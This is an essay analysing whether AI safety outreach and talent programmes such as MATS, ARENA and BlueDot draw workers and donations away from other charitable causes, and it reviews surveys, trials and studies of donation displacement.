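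AI safety outreach could have drawn people away from earning to give even if the share of members doing it truly rose, because the share might have risen further without the outreach. EA's funding shrank after 2021, as Ballan notes, and that gave members a new reason to earn and donate. For example, if the funding shortage alone would have raised the share to 18%, but outreach drew 3% of all members into direct work instead, the survey would still have recorded a rise to 15%.

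The published share of people earning to give also doesn't measure where they donate or how much. An engineer who switches from funding malaria nets to funding AI safety research counts as earning to give in both surveys, though the malaria charity has lost all of her donations. If one trader stops earning to give, the lost donations could exceed what dozens of typical new donors contribute.

The apparent fall in earning to give, from 37.8% in 2019 to 15%, could be entirely due to a change in the survey question. The 2019 question asked which career paths people planned to follow, and they could choose as many as they liked. Some 219 people chose both earning to give and working for an EA organisation. Of the 1,877 people who answered, 283 chose only earning to give, which is also about 15%. That match is probably a coincidence, since a plan isn't a main strategy.

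### What influenced people already in AI safety

Most EA Survey respondents don't work on AI. In 2023, Coefficient Giving instead surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and research organisations and some people early in their careers. Respondents named the four most important influences on their career path, without a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team was supporting. The most common were university groups (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%) and EA conferences (12%).

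Bergal gives several reasons for caution. The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do outreach. Respondents knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, so programmes it funded may have come to mind more easily. Most of the influences dated from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal warns against treating the results as up to date. Only six respondents named MATS and only five named the online AI safety course, so the 60% can't be used as an estimate for the programmes that now train most newcomers.

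The survey is also biased because it went to people for whom outreach had worked or looked likely to work. Someone who left a charity for a fellowship, failed to find a job and went back would probably not have received it. The 60% therefore can't be used as the success rate of outreach.

Outreach can be an important influence on people who would have moved into AI safety anyway. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he would probably have entered the field anyway, though a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance there, thought that being around people at Oxford who took AI safety seriously had perhaps sped her up by six months, though this then led to a summer fellowship. If outreach only brings a move forward by six months, AI safety gains only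 six months of work, and the person's earlier path loses only six months.

Other respondents may have changed direction completely. If so, the survey makes both large benefits and large displacement more plausible, since a programme has to be able to change careers to take people from other causes. Many of the leading influences were also part of EA, where people tend to have other altruistic plans. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, went from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI risk during a physics doctorate. He ranks his university EA group as the most important influence. Aric Floyd, who presents the AI in Context videos, found GiveWell in his late teens by searching for the most effective charities.

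Neither account includes an estimate of what climate campaigns or GiveWell's charities would otherwise have received, and the published survey results don't include what respondents gave up. The team didn't need to know what people had left behind to find out whether its grants had changed careers, but that information is necessary for judging whether outreach backfires.

### A question that would measure displacement

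A commenter on *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* was considering leaving earning to give for AI safety, and at the time donated only to animal welfare. If they did so and stopped donating, the EA Survey might record one fewer person earning to give and one more researcher, and Coefficient Giving's questions might record the programme that persuaded them. Neither set of answers would show that animal charities had lost a donor.

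Researchers could measure displacement by asking recruits how many hours they worked for each cause in the past year and how much they donated to each. They would then ask what those figures would have been if the recruits had never come across the programme. For every cause except AI safety, the difference between the two answers is the displacement, before allowing for replacements. If the commenter would have given $5,000 to animal charities and now gives them $1,000, the loss is $4,000.

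People are bad at guessing what they would otherwise have done, and someone who has changed her life to work on AI has a motive to play down what she left. It would help to survey people when they apply to a programme, before they know whether they have a place. They could state their current work, donations and five-year plans, and answer again one year and five years later. The researchers would have to keep in touch with people who dropped out or went home, because another cause may have lost their work or donations without AI safety gaining anything.

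Charities could also collect evidence themselves. A health charity, for example, could ask departing staff where they are going and lapsed donors where they now give. This wouldn't reveal whether outreach caused their move, and some people wouldn't reply. But it would include people who left to look for AI safety jobs and never got one, whom Coefficient Giving's survey was unlikely to reach.

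## What evaluations of outreach programmes count and leave out

Most charities don't ask where their departing staff and donors go. Outreach programmes do survey the people they recruit, but they tend to ask what people do now and what helped them get there, as in Coefficient Giving's influence survey. Few ask what work or money another cause would otherwise have received, so most published results measure the gain to AI safety but not the loss to other causes.

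### Research years with and without a programme

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which models the benefit of several student programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. A professor's year counts as ten quality-adjusted years, and a doctoral student's as a tenth of one. Work on trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) counts ten times as much as the same hours on adversarial robustness.

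CAIS measures a programme's benefit as the number of research years it expects with the programme minus the number it expects without it. In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, so the programme can expect 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 for all ten. Without the programme, the students have the same chance of a research career, but in areas that CAIS thinks have little relevance to AI safety. CAIS sets the relevance of that work to zero in its model, so it subtracts nothing from the 11.6.

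For real programmes, the model also adjusts for differences in ability, for people who leave AI, and for delay, counting research a year from now as worth 20% less than research today. It estimates that a student group at a top university produces 50 research years for $350,000, while the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high school students that came with a scholarship, produces 43 for $9 million. But the model counts only technical safety research, and Atlas mainly taught rationality. CAIS hadn't discussed the Atlas numbers with the fellowship's key organisers, and it called most of the model's assumptions first-pass guesses.

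Giving other careers a value of zero makes sense if CAIS only wants to know how much safety research its money buys, but it prevents the measure from detecting displacement. If every member of the student group would otherwise have developed malaria vaccines, the estimated benefit would still be 50 research years, the same as if they would all have designed phone games. The measure also misses some gains, because it gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a student who goes into AI policy adds nothing to the estimate.

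CAIS's modellers suggested that users could set an exchange rate between research years and other goods. One possible rate comes from their estimate that $500,000 would buy 84 research years from a very talented scientist, or about $6,000 each. At that price, the student group's 50 research years are worth about $300,000. Three members who would otherwise each have given $20,000 a year to charity for five years would cancel that benefit, if a dollar does equal good in either place. But they also estimate that $250,000 spent on a doctoral student buys only 8.7 research years, or about $29,000 each. At that price, it would take 15 such donors. A research year could also be worth much more than it costs to someone who thinks AI safety is badly short of researchers.

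The answer also depends on the adjustments for productivity, delay and people leaving AI. Before these adjustments, the model estimated 980 research years for the student group and 3,100 for Atlas. The adjustments cut both figures drastically but did not change how the four student programmes ranked on cost-effectiveness. The model may therefore help a funder choose between student programmes even if the adjustments are badly wrong. Judging whether a programme does net harm requires the absolute number, which is much less reliable.

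### The cost of a new researcher

AI Safety Camp, which brings people together in small teams to work on research projects, has a simpler measure: the funding needed to produce one new AI safety researcher. The organisers commissioned an assessment from a consultancy, Arb Research, and shared a preliminary estimate of $12,000–30,000 while appealing for money to keep the programme running. They acknowledged the conflict of interest in paying for their own assessment. Arb's main evaluator had no connection to the camp, although someone else at Arb had taken part in early editions.

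Counting new researchers is better than counting participants, because it leaves out people who would have become researchers anyway. But the cost per new researcher includes only what the camp spends. Suppose that one in five new researchers would otherwise have given $20,000 a year to other causes for five years. Those causes lose $100,000 per donor, or $20,000 per new researcher, which brings the full cost to $32,000–50,000 per new researcher. If the donors would instead have given the survey median of $2,000 a year, the lost donations add only $2,000 per new researcher.

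People who try and fail to find AI safety work could add more to the full cost than people who succeed. Suppose that for every new researcher, ten other participants spend a year looking for such work without finding any, and one in five of them would otherwise have donated $20,000 that year. That adds $40,000 per new researcher and raises the full cost to $72,000–90,000. Nobody has measured these shares for the camp, but if they are roughly right, an evaluator who follows up only the successes could miss most of the loss.

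We can judge whether the camp backfires by comparing the value of a new researcher with the loss to other causes, leaving aside the camp's own spending. EA employers' median estimate of the advantage of a first-choice junior hire was $50,000, which is more than the $20,000 loss but less than the $60,000 loss that includes the failures. Their average estimate, $88,737, is more than both.

### Subtracting the earlier path

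80,000 Hours has come closest to including displacement. Its staff have said they compare the value of someone's new option with the value of what that person would have done otherwise, then allow for the chance that others in the community would soon have persuaded the person anyway.

The team looks for the career changes that seem to have done the most good, and often interviews the person and others who can assess the work. One year a third party did the interviews, so that people would feel less pressure to give flattering answers. The team makes a rough estimate of each person's impact. It also makes similar estimates for a random sample of the much larger group whose changes meet set criteria, and compares the results with the top cases. A staff member estimated that all this took around 5–10% of the team's time in recent years.

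For instance, if the ten top cases were worth 100 units each and a sample from 300 others averaged 2 units, the estimated total would be 1,600 units, 1,000 of them from the top ten. An evaluator who sampled at random from all 310 people could easily miss those ten.

Large losses are just as easy to miss, and the same method includes no search for them. If one recruit in a hundred gave up something as valuable as the London trader's donations, a random sample of 20 would include such a person less than a fifth of the time. 80,000 Hours could search for the recruits who gave up the most as carefully as it searches for its best successes. It would need to interview both the recruits and someone at the charity that lost them.

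The staff thought the earlier path mattered less than it might seem, because someone who moves to a better option may double their impact or multiply it by ten. Subtracting what they would otherwise have done then takes only 10–50% off the estimate. This range holds only if the new work is at least twice as good as the old. If a recruit leaves work worth 10 units for work worth 8, the true result is a loss of 2, but an evaluator who always took off 50% would record a gain of 4. A discount in that range can make an estimate of the benefit more realistic, but it can't show that outreach backfired.

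A reader also asked why 80,000 Hours didn't count only the recruit's advantage over the next-best candidate for jobs at central EA organisations. Its staff cited a 2017 survey in which such organisations highly valued additional hires even after allowing for replacement, but the reader had the impression that these employers usually had several good candidates.

The organisation's newer video programme is much further from having such a measure. At the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours reviewed the first two long films on its channel AI in Context. The one about the *AI 2027* forecast had 8.9 million views and cost about 11 cents per hour watched, including staff time. But the team had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything differently afterwards. It guessed that an hour of watching was worth somewhere between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website. On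 that guess, the film cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading.

Most viewers probably had no charitable plans to change, and the team thought they were much less selected than its readers. But with an audience this size, very rare effects add up. If one viewer per million views stopped giving $20,000 a year for five years, other causes would lose about $900,000, over five times what the film cost to make. Gaining one excellent researcher per million views could easily outweigh that loss. When someone who evaluates animal advocacy asked in the comments what the team was trying to achieve, the team replied that choosing a final measure was its biggest open question.

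### Job rates at MATS, ARENA and BlueDot

Training programmes are easier to evaluate because their organisers know who took part. ARENA, which teaches machine learning skills for safety research in London, surveyed both of its 2026 cohorts at the end of the course. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and in the third quarter of 2025 it ran another survey that reached people from later cohorts.

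| Survey | Who answered | Work in AI safety | Evidence on the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, January–February 2026 | All 29 participants | 4 in hiring processes | 1 hiring process came about through the course |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | All 26 who finished | 6 with confirmed jobs, 6 more in hiring processes | 2 hiring processes came about through the course |
| MATS, 2024 | 72 alumni, a 46% response | 49% in jobs or internships, 29% doing independent research | 78% said a publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened otherwise |
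| MATS, 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to answer, with no response rate | Inconsistent figures | Alumni's own views of how the programme helped |

A course's job rate can be very different from its effect on hiring, as the summer course shows. Six of the 26 participants (23%) had full-time AI safety jobs to go to, but all six had their offers before the course began. The course prompted two hiring processes, which ARENA describes as "counterfactual placements", though neither had led to a job by the last day. Over both cohorts, three of the 55 participants were in a hiring process because of the course. More such cases will probably follow, since most of the others were applying for jobs or planned to, but a survey on the last day can't include them.

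The only alternative ARENA asks about is another way of learning the material. The summer participants guessed they would have needed 9.6 weeks on average to learn it alone, compared with five weeks on the course. If saving that time is the course's only effect, AI safety gains less than five weeks of a person's time and their earlier path loses about as little. However, one participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation that made the learning happen at all. For someone like that, the course might change a whole career, and both the gain and the loss could amount to years of work.

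The participants' backgrounds suggest that many had few other career plans left to give up. Eight of the 26 already worked in AI safety or were on fellowships, and ARENA advertises mainly through channels whose readers know the field. But the summer group also included people with training in epidemiology. If one of them would otherwise have spent the next decade working on infectious disease, their departure could matter, and neither the self-study question nor the job rate would show it.

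Fewer than half of MATS alumni answered the 2024 survey. Of the 72 who did (46%), 78% worked on alignment. Depending on how many of the roughly 85 others also did, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%. People who had left the field had less reason to reply, so the true share is probably below 78%.

MATS also asked its alumni whether the programme had made any of their outcomes worse. The examples given were job offers and publications, which steered people towards thinking about their careers rather than causes they had left. Some answers still hint at displacement. A former machine learning engineer said they might have become a better engineer if they had stayed in their job. Another respondent said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better. This was the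 closest the survey came to measuring displacement, but the answer doesn't say what the person would have done instead.

The 2025 survey is harder to use. In its most recent cohort, 94% of the 18 respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models). Some people may be counted in both groups, but the written summary gives 50–80% or more for safety organisations, even though no cohort in the table is below 83%. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

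Alumni's accounts of how the programme helped them are more informative. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills let someone do work that might otherwise not get done. A stronger CV or a reference may only help them get a job that another applicant would have taken, which may add little to AI safety, while the loss to the recruit's old cause is just as large.

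BlueDot says on its website that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. That rate includes both people who changed direction because of the course and people who were already heading for such roles. An evaluation of its 2022 alignment course separated the two groups. By 2024, 123 graduates, or 37% of the cohort, worked roughly full-time on AI safety, but 18 had been doing so when the course started. BlueDot estimated that 20 of the rest, about 6% of the cohort, would not have been in the field without the course, and that the course had helped the other 85 enter it sooner or in a better way.

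BlueDot reached that estimate by comparing people's 2024 survey answers with the career plans they wrote in 2022. Those plans are a good basis for the counterfactual because they were written before anyone knew how things would turn out. They might also show what some of the 20 had intended to do for other causes, but BlueDot used them to work out what AI safety had gained.

BlueDot said it would judge its planned operations course mainly by how many participants got jobs at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and by whether graduates worked in AI safety about three months later. Neither measure accounts for the work participants leave, so a manager who left a well-run vaccination programme for the institute would count as a complete success, just like one who left a chain of gyms.

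Other career programmes count donations alongside jobs. High Impact Professionals, which helps people move into work that does more good, reported more than 50 career changes and about 70 new giving pledges in 2025, and valued its counterfactual impact at $2.5 million. An AI safety programme could also measure its impact in dollars and subtract the donations its recruits cancel. It would have to choose a dollar value for a year of safety research, which would be controversial, but leaving the donations out treats them as worth nothing.

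### What programmes can do about displacement

The easiest improvement would be to ask applicants what they will do if they don't get a place, including what job they expect to have in a year, which cause it would help, and how much they expect to donate. Applicants to MATS currently give their background, experience and motivation. For its 2026 summer cohort, MATS scored candidates for empirical research by a formula that gave half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical skills and 15% to soft skills, with no weight for the value of what a candidate would leave.

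Counting the value of the work that recruits give up would change some decisions about whom to accept. Suppose one applicant would add 50 units of good in AI safety but give up work worth 30, while another would add 40 and give up nothing of value to others. A programme that counts only the good done in AI safety picks the first and gains 20 units overall, when it could have gained 40. The work given up is valued here by how much it benefits other people, not the recruit. An engineer who earns $250,000 and donates nothing is therefore a better recruit than an equally skilled engineer who gives half her pay away, because charities lose no donations if the first engineer changes jobs.

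If good works counted against applicants, they would soon notice, and someone who runs a food bank might leave it off the form. A programme that rejected people for being generous would also get complaints, some of them justified. The people with the strongest alternatives are often the strongest candidates too, and an applicant who would add 500 units of value is worth recruiting even if she leaves work worth 100. I think programmes should ask what applicants would otherwise do, but keep the answers from the people who select them and use those answers only afterwards, for career advice and evaluation.

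Recruiting is less awkward among people who would otherwise do less good. AI safety groups that attract students with no interest in EA, as at MIT, already do this without trying. A programme could also advertise to software engineers and physicists before advertising at global health conferences. Fewer of its applicants would already care about doing good, and some might later leave for better-paid work.

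Programmes can also let people try AI safety without leaving their jobs. BlueDot offers part-time courses of 25 to 40 hours. ARENA's course lasts five weeks, and it gave its summer cohort about six weeks' notice so they could arrange leave instead of resigning. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, but ARENA said a fall would have been equally useful. If a participant finds that she dislikes the work and returns to her clinic, the clinic has lost only about five weeks of her work.

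About 2,200 people applied for the 2026 summer cohort at MATS, which made around 120 offers, so it rejected about 17 people for each one it accepted. If only 5% of the rejected applicants spent another year looking for AI safety work when they could have been useful elsewhere, other causes would lose about 104 years of work, or nearly one year per accepted fellow, and AI safety would gain little.

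This makes the wording of a rejection more important than it seems. Kairos has tried to write decision emails that redirect some applicants without discouraging others, but those aims conflict if everyone gets the same email. A talented applicant who missed by one place should be encouraged to apply again, while a nurse who came near the bottom needs to hear that her present work is valuable. If the programme had asked both about their alternatives when they applied, it could send them different emails and ask a year later what they had done.

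## What trials and natural experiments show about displacement

AI safety programmes could ask both accepted and rejected applicants what they had done a year later and compare the answers, but they rarely seem to do this. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of AI safety outreach that measures careers or donations. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an EA Forum post, reports on an AI search of the published results of 17 programmes, after which all the figures were checked against the live pages. None of the 17 had published results for a control group or any follow-up of rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

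*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, a registered trial, is designed to test how people respond to news about the job market. The researchers plan to email more than 100,000 people, then give half of those who take part information about AI adding to workers' abilities and the other half information about AI replacing workers. If someone gives up on accounting because software may soon do the work, that doesn't show that AI safety outreach takes workers or donations away from other causes.

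The closest evidence comes from career advice for animal advocates, appeals after disasters, and scientists who change subject. It bears on whether recruiting for one cause takes effort from other causes or increases the total. If a new appeal raises $100 and other charities lose $100 as a result, the total hasn't grown. If they lose $20, the displacement rate is 20%, and the appeal does net harm only if a dollar does more than five times as much good at the charities that lost it.

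### Two trials of career advice

Animal Advocacy Careers ran two randomised trials, one of advising calls lasting about an hour and one of a nine-week online course. The calls resembled those 80,000 Hours gives. In each trial, the charity invited half the applicants to take part and sent the other half an apology saying it couldn't offer them the service. It surveyed both halves six months after they applied.

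| | Advising calls | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course, 42 finished it |
| Clearest reported difference | Career-related actions | Career plans |

People offered a call were about 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they had found a new role in which they could help animals. Those offered the course were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to have made small changes to their long-term career plans. Neither service seemed to change attitudes, such as which causes people put first.

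These differences may be due to chance. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data by other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The charity took some reassurance from its own further analyses, but the trial of calls was too small to establish an effect of ten percentage points. If 30% of the control group and 40% of the invited group had found new roles, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points either way, even if everyone had answered the survey.

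Many people didn't answer the survey, and more of them were in the control groups. A commenter who had discussed the study with the charity thought this was serious enough to doubt whether either service had any effect. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people find a new job in each group, so the advice does nothing. In the invited group, 28 of those 30 reply, along with 42 of the other 70, so the success rate among respondents is 40%. In the control group, half of those with new jobs and half of those without reply, so the rate is 30% and the survey shows a false ten-point effect.

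The charity also looked people up on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids most of this problem. It found those results promising, but judging whether a job is better for animals is subjective, and a year is a short time to change careers.

People offered a call were about 20 percentage points more likely than those not offered one to say they had changed which nonprofits they gave to or volunteered for. The charity counted this as a success, and it may have been one, but each switch probably took money or help from another nonprofit. That nonprofit could have been a less effective animal charity or a malaria charity. The charity also counted people who had substantially changed how much they gave or volunteered, which could include someone who cut her donations to take a lower-paid job.

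If the results carry over to AI safety, it is plausible that one conversation can redirect donations before it changes anyone's job. The results don't support the claim that outreach backfires. A call that changes few careers adds little to AI safety but also draws few people away from other work.

### Whether a new appeal takes money from other charities

Economists can measure displaced donations much more precisely, because banks and tax offices record them. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses the records of 107,559 people in Britain who gave through Charities Aid Foundation accounts. Between June 2009 and July 2014, these donors made 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities. The Disasters Emergency Committee, a joint fundraising body for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals during that period. The researchers compared daily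 donations in the 20 weeks after each appeal with donations at other times, adjusting for season, day of the week and public holidays.

In the first five weeks, donations to the committee and its members ran at nearly five times their usual level, and donations to other charities rose by about 10%. Donations to other charities then fell below their usual level for the next five weeks, because donors had made some of those gifts early. Across all 20 weeks, other charities received about as much as they would have anyway, and total donations were almost 7% higher.

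If every extra pound for disaster relief had come from other charities, their income would have dropped by 4.5%, and the data clearly rule that out. The evidence against a small loss is weaker. The central estimate is that other charities' income fell by 0.8%, which the researchers treat as zero. If that estimate is exactly right, other charities lost roughly 18 pence for each extra pound given to disaster relief.

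The effect also differed between causes. Health charities received about 5% less over the 20 weeks, although this could be due to chance because the researchers tested several categories. The fall is not evidence that malaria-net charities lost donations, since the classification puts charities that promote welfare abroad under "international", and donations to other international charities rose in the first weeks after an appeal. Scharf and colleagues (2022) reported the same main pattern in the published study.

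MacAskill was among those who had worried that big campaigns succeed at other charities' expense, a concern Scharf and colleagues thought exaggerated. The donors they studied were unusually generous, with just over half in the top tenth of British givers, so they are a better guide to people who earn to give than average households are. But money in these accounts can only go to charity, and an appeal may have led some donors to give away a balance that another charity would have received a year later, after the 20 weeks were over.

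In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) matched American tax data for 2002 to 2017 with the paths of 327 fatal tornadoes. Tornadoes are hard to predict and strike a narrow strip of land, so people elsewhere in the state hear about the damage without suffering it. Among people living in the same state but more than 20 miles from the path, donations to all causes rose by about $2.2 million for each death. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to more than $4 million.

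The total wouldn't have risen if people had only moved money between charities. Deryugina and Marx also checked the income of charities based where the extra donors lived and found no significant fall. In an earlier draft, they estimated that donations rose by just over $1 million per death and ruled out displacement of more than 16%. At 16%, an appeal would backfire only if a dollar did more than about six times as much good at the charities that lost it. But the abstract of the published version (Deryugina and Marx, 2021) doesn't repeat that limit. They also couldn't detect losses to charities in other states, such as a malaria charity based in New York.

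Other studies have found more displacement. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues) found that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, while political donations fell by 18.8%. These are percentages of different totals, so they don't show how many dollars politicians lost for each dollar the Red Cross gained. Six weeks is also too short to tell whether political donors cancelled their donations or only delayed them. In many laboratory experiments, people who get the chance to give to one charity give less to others. Deryugina and Marx quote a review of the whole literature that calls the evidence "decidedly mixed".

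Most of this suggests that AI safety charities could raise money from the public without taking much from other causes. It is less reassuring about EA donors, because someone who has pledged a tenth of her income may treat the pledge as a budget, so that every dollar she gives to AI safety is taken from another cause. Deryugina and Marx point out that if donors keep a separate mental account for charity, the supply of donations may be completely fixed. Giving also returns to normal within weeks of a disaster, while a donor who becomes convinced by the case for AI safety may redirect her giving for decades.

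Telethons are a closer match to AI safety outreach because they raise money for ongoing needs. Scharf and colleagues looked at the two largest in Britain and found that donations to other charities rose afterward and didn't fall back during the ten weeks they studied. But some people who do AI safety outreach tell their audience that the charities they already support are less important, which telethon hosts don't do.

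### Researchers who change subject

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for research on particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to move scientists even a short distance from their existing work. If AI safety is similar, grants for established epidemiologists won't draw many of them out of infectious disease, and those who do move will be expensive to recruit. Students should be easier to persuade because they have less invested in a subject. When a student switches, the other cause loses less accumulated work, but it may lose a whole career.

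In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied how people already in a field respond when many others arrive, using the migration of Soviet mathematicians to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. The newcomers were concentrated in certain areas of mathematics, and American mathematicians tended to move away from those areas. This suggests that crowding mattered more to them than the chance to learn from new colleagues.

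This evidence suggests that AI safety could gain fewer workers than it recruits, because some of the people already there would leave for other topics. If they joined other causes, outreach would move people into those causes as well as out of them. But a researcher crowded out of AI safety might just as easily go to an AI company. The comparison is also loose, because the Soviet mathematicians entered a profession with a limited number of university posts, while AI safety has been adding jobs quickly.

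### Why careers are harder to share than donations

The displacement rates from disaster appeals depend on donors being able to support several causes in the same year, such as malaria nets and AI safety. People can rarely hold two full-time jobs, so when an animal advocate takes a post at an AI safety organisation, animal advocacy loses nearly all of her working hours. The rates from appeals are therefore too low for people who already work full-time for another cause.

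Recruits who leave ordinary jobs take no hours from any charity, so they add to the total hours spent on charitable work. If a programme recruits 100 people, and 15 leave full-time work for other causes while 85 leave ordinary jobs, the displacement rate in hours is 15%. That is similar to the rate in the donation studies, but it depends entirely on the mix of recruits.

Donations can also rise when people change jobs. Over five years, Animal Advocacy Careers filled 105 roles at animal charities and led people to make 12 pledges to give a tenth of their income. These figures have no control group, but an outreach programme that promoted giving as well as jobs might replace some of the donations its recruits stop making.

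### A trial that would measure displacement

One objection to a trial is that it denies useful training to half of the people who want it. This was a real problem for Animal Advocacy Careers, which put half of its applicants in control groups and said it wouldn't do so again. The objection matters much less where a programme has to turn people away anyway. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says that fellowships and courses get far more applicants than organisations can accept.

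A programme could admit its strongest applicants as usual, reject those who are clearly unsuitable, and choose among the rest by lottery. Every applicant would answer the questions suggested earlier, about their work, donations and plans, before the lottery and then every year for at least five years. The programme might find, for example, that for every 100 places, six more people work in AI safety, one fewer works for an animal charity, and other causes receive $10,000 less a year. Readers could then decide for themselves how much each of those changes matters.

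The trial would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect that BlueDot Impact estimates for its 2022 alignment course, a rise from 31% to 37% in the share working in AI safety. According to *2022 AI alignment course*, that course had 450 applicants and 342 places and cost £440 per student. It was too small for such a trial and turned away too few people to form a control group, but several programmes could pool their applicants, and teaching 1,000 people at that price would cost £440,000.

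Displacement is much harder to detect than recruitment. If a course recruits 6% of its participants and one in ten of those recruits leaves useful work elsewhere, other causes lose only 0.6% of participants. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4.4% in the share who work for other causes would take nearly 20,000 people in each group. Researchers would do better to randomise separately among applicants who already work for another cause or give a lot to one. If the course cut the share who stayed in their old work from 60% to 50%, about 400 people in each group would be enough to detect the change. Researchers could then estimate displacement across the whole programme by multiplying this effect by the share of such people it admits.

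Donations need a different remedy because a few very large gifts can outweigh all the others. If one trader who donates heavily were in the control group, a harmless course could appear to reduce giving sharply. Researchers could remove much of this noise by comparing each person's giving with what they gave before they applied. They could also put the biggest donors in matched pairs and admit one from each pair.

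Even a large, well-run trial could mislead if the two groups compete for the same jobs. Suppose there are 100 people in each group and AI safety employers have 40 jobs for them. Without the course, each group would get 20 jobs. With it, the trained group gets 26 and the control group gets 14. The groups differ by 12 percentage points, but AI safety employers still hire only 40 people. If the six people in the control group who missed out stayed at their health charities, the trial would exaggerate displacement in the same way. To avoid this, programmes could offer places to most qualified applicants in some cities and only a few in others, then compare whole cities. That would require many more people and wouldn't work well for remote jobs.

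Animal Advocacy Careers' experience suggests spending generously on follow-up. The commenter who doubted its results recommended paying participants large sums to respond and having someone check their LinkedIn pages without knowing which group they were in. LinkedIn doesn't show donations, so the researchers would also have to ask for receipts. One funder that could pay for this is Coefficient Giving, which found that the career programmes that applied to it varied widely in how they monitor their outcomes.

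Programmes could start more cheaply by comparing applicants from earlier years who just got in with those who just missed a place. All 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* score their applicants and keep their contact details, so each could trace the people who missed out. Applicants a point or two apart are probably much alike, and nobody would be denied a place for the sake of the study. Few people score that close to the cutoff in any one year, so a single programme would struggle to detect anything except a very large effect. The comparison would also leave out the strongest applicants, who may have the most to offer AI safety and be the greatest loss to another cause.

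## What jobs and funding in 2025 and 2026 say about workers and donors

Even a perfect trial would measure only how many donors became workers. Whether those moves did harm depends on the value of one more donor and one more worker. Both values have changed since 2025 because AI safety has far more money than before and may soon have much more.

### How much of the new money has arrived

Donors gave AI safety about $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient supplied the 2025 figure privately, so readers have to take it on trust. Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the writer.

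A much larger sum may follow. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026), head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could give $37–100 billion a year across all causes once both companies are public. Americans now give about $600 billion a year to charity, according to *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, so this would raise the total by 6–17%.

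Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Within a week the shares had fallen below their issue price, but *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, still put the company's value at more than $1 trillion.

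OpenAI is still private. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported in September that the company's chief executive thought it was a bad time to go public. By December, OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it expected.

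Most of the money in the table below has therefore been promised but not yet given. The Anthropic figures come from KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (an Associated Press report) and UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's estimates. The OpenAI figure is Ransohoff's.

| Source of money | Size | Position in late November 2026 |
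|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, about $80 billion at $95 a share | First commitment is $200 million to study AI's impact on workers |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching of those pledges | About $53 billion | Depends on employees keeping their pledges |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares, or $112 billion at the issue price | Founders can revoke their pledges |
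| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, about $220 billion in May | OpenAI hasn't listed |

These values move with the share price. The Public Benefit Fund's shares were worth about $80 billion at $95 each, about $70 billion at the issue price of $83, and less than that by 24 November. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* points out that founders and employees may not honour their pledges. They may also put the money into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them choose the charities later.

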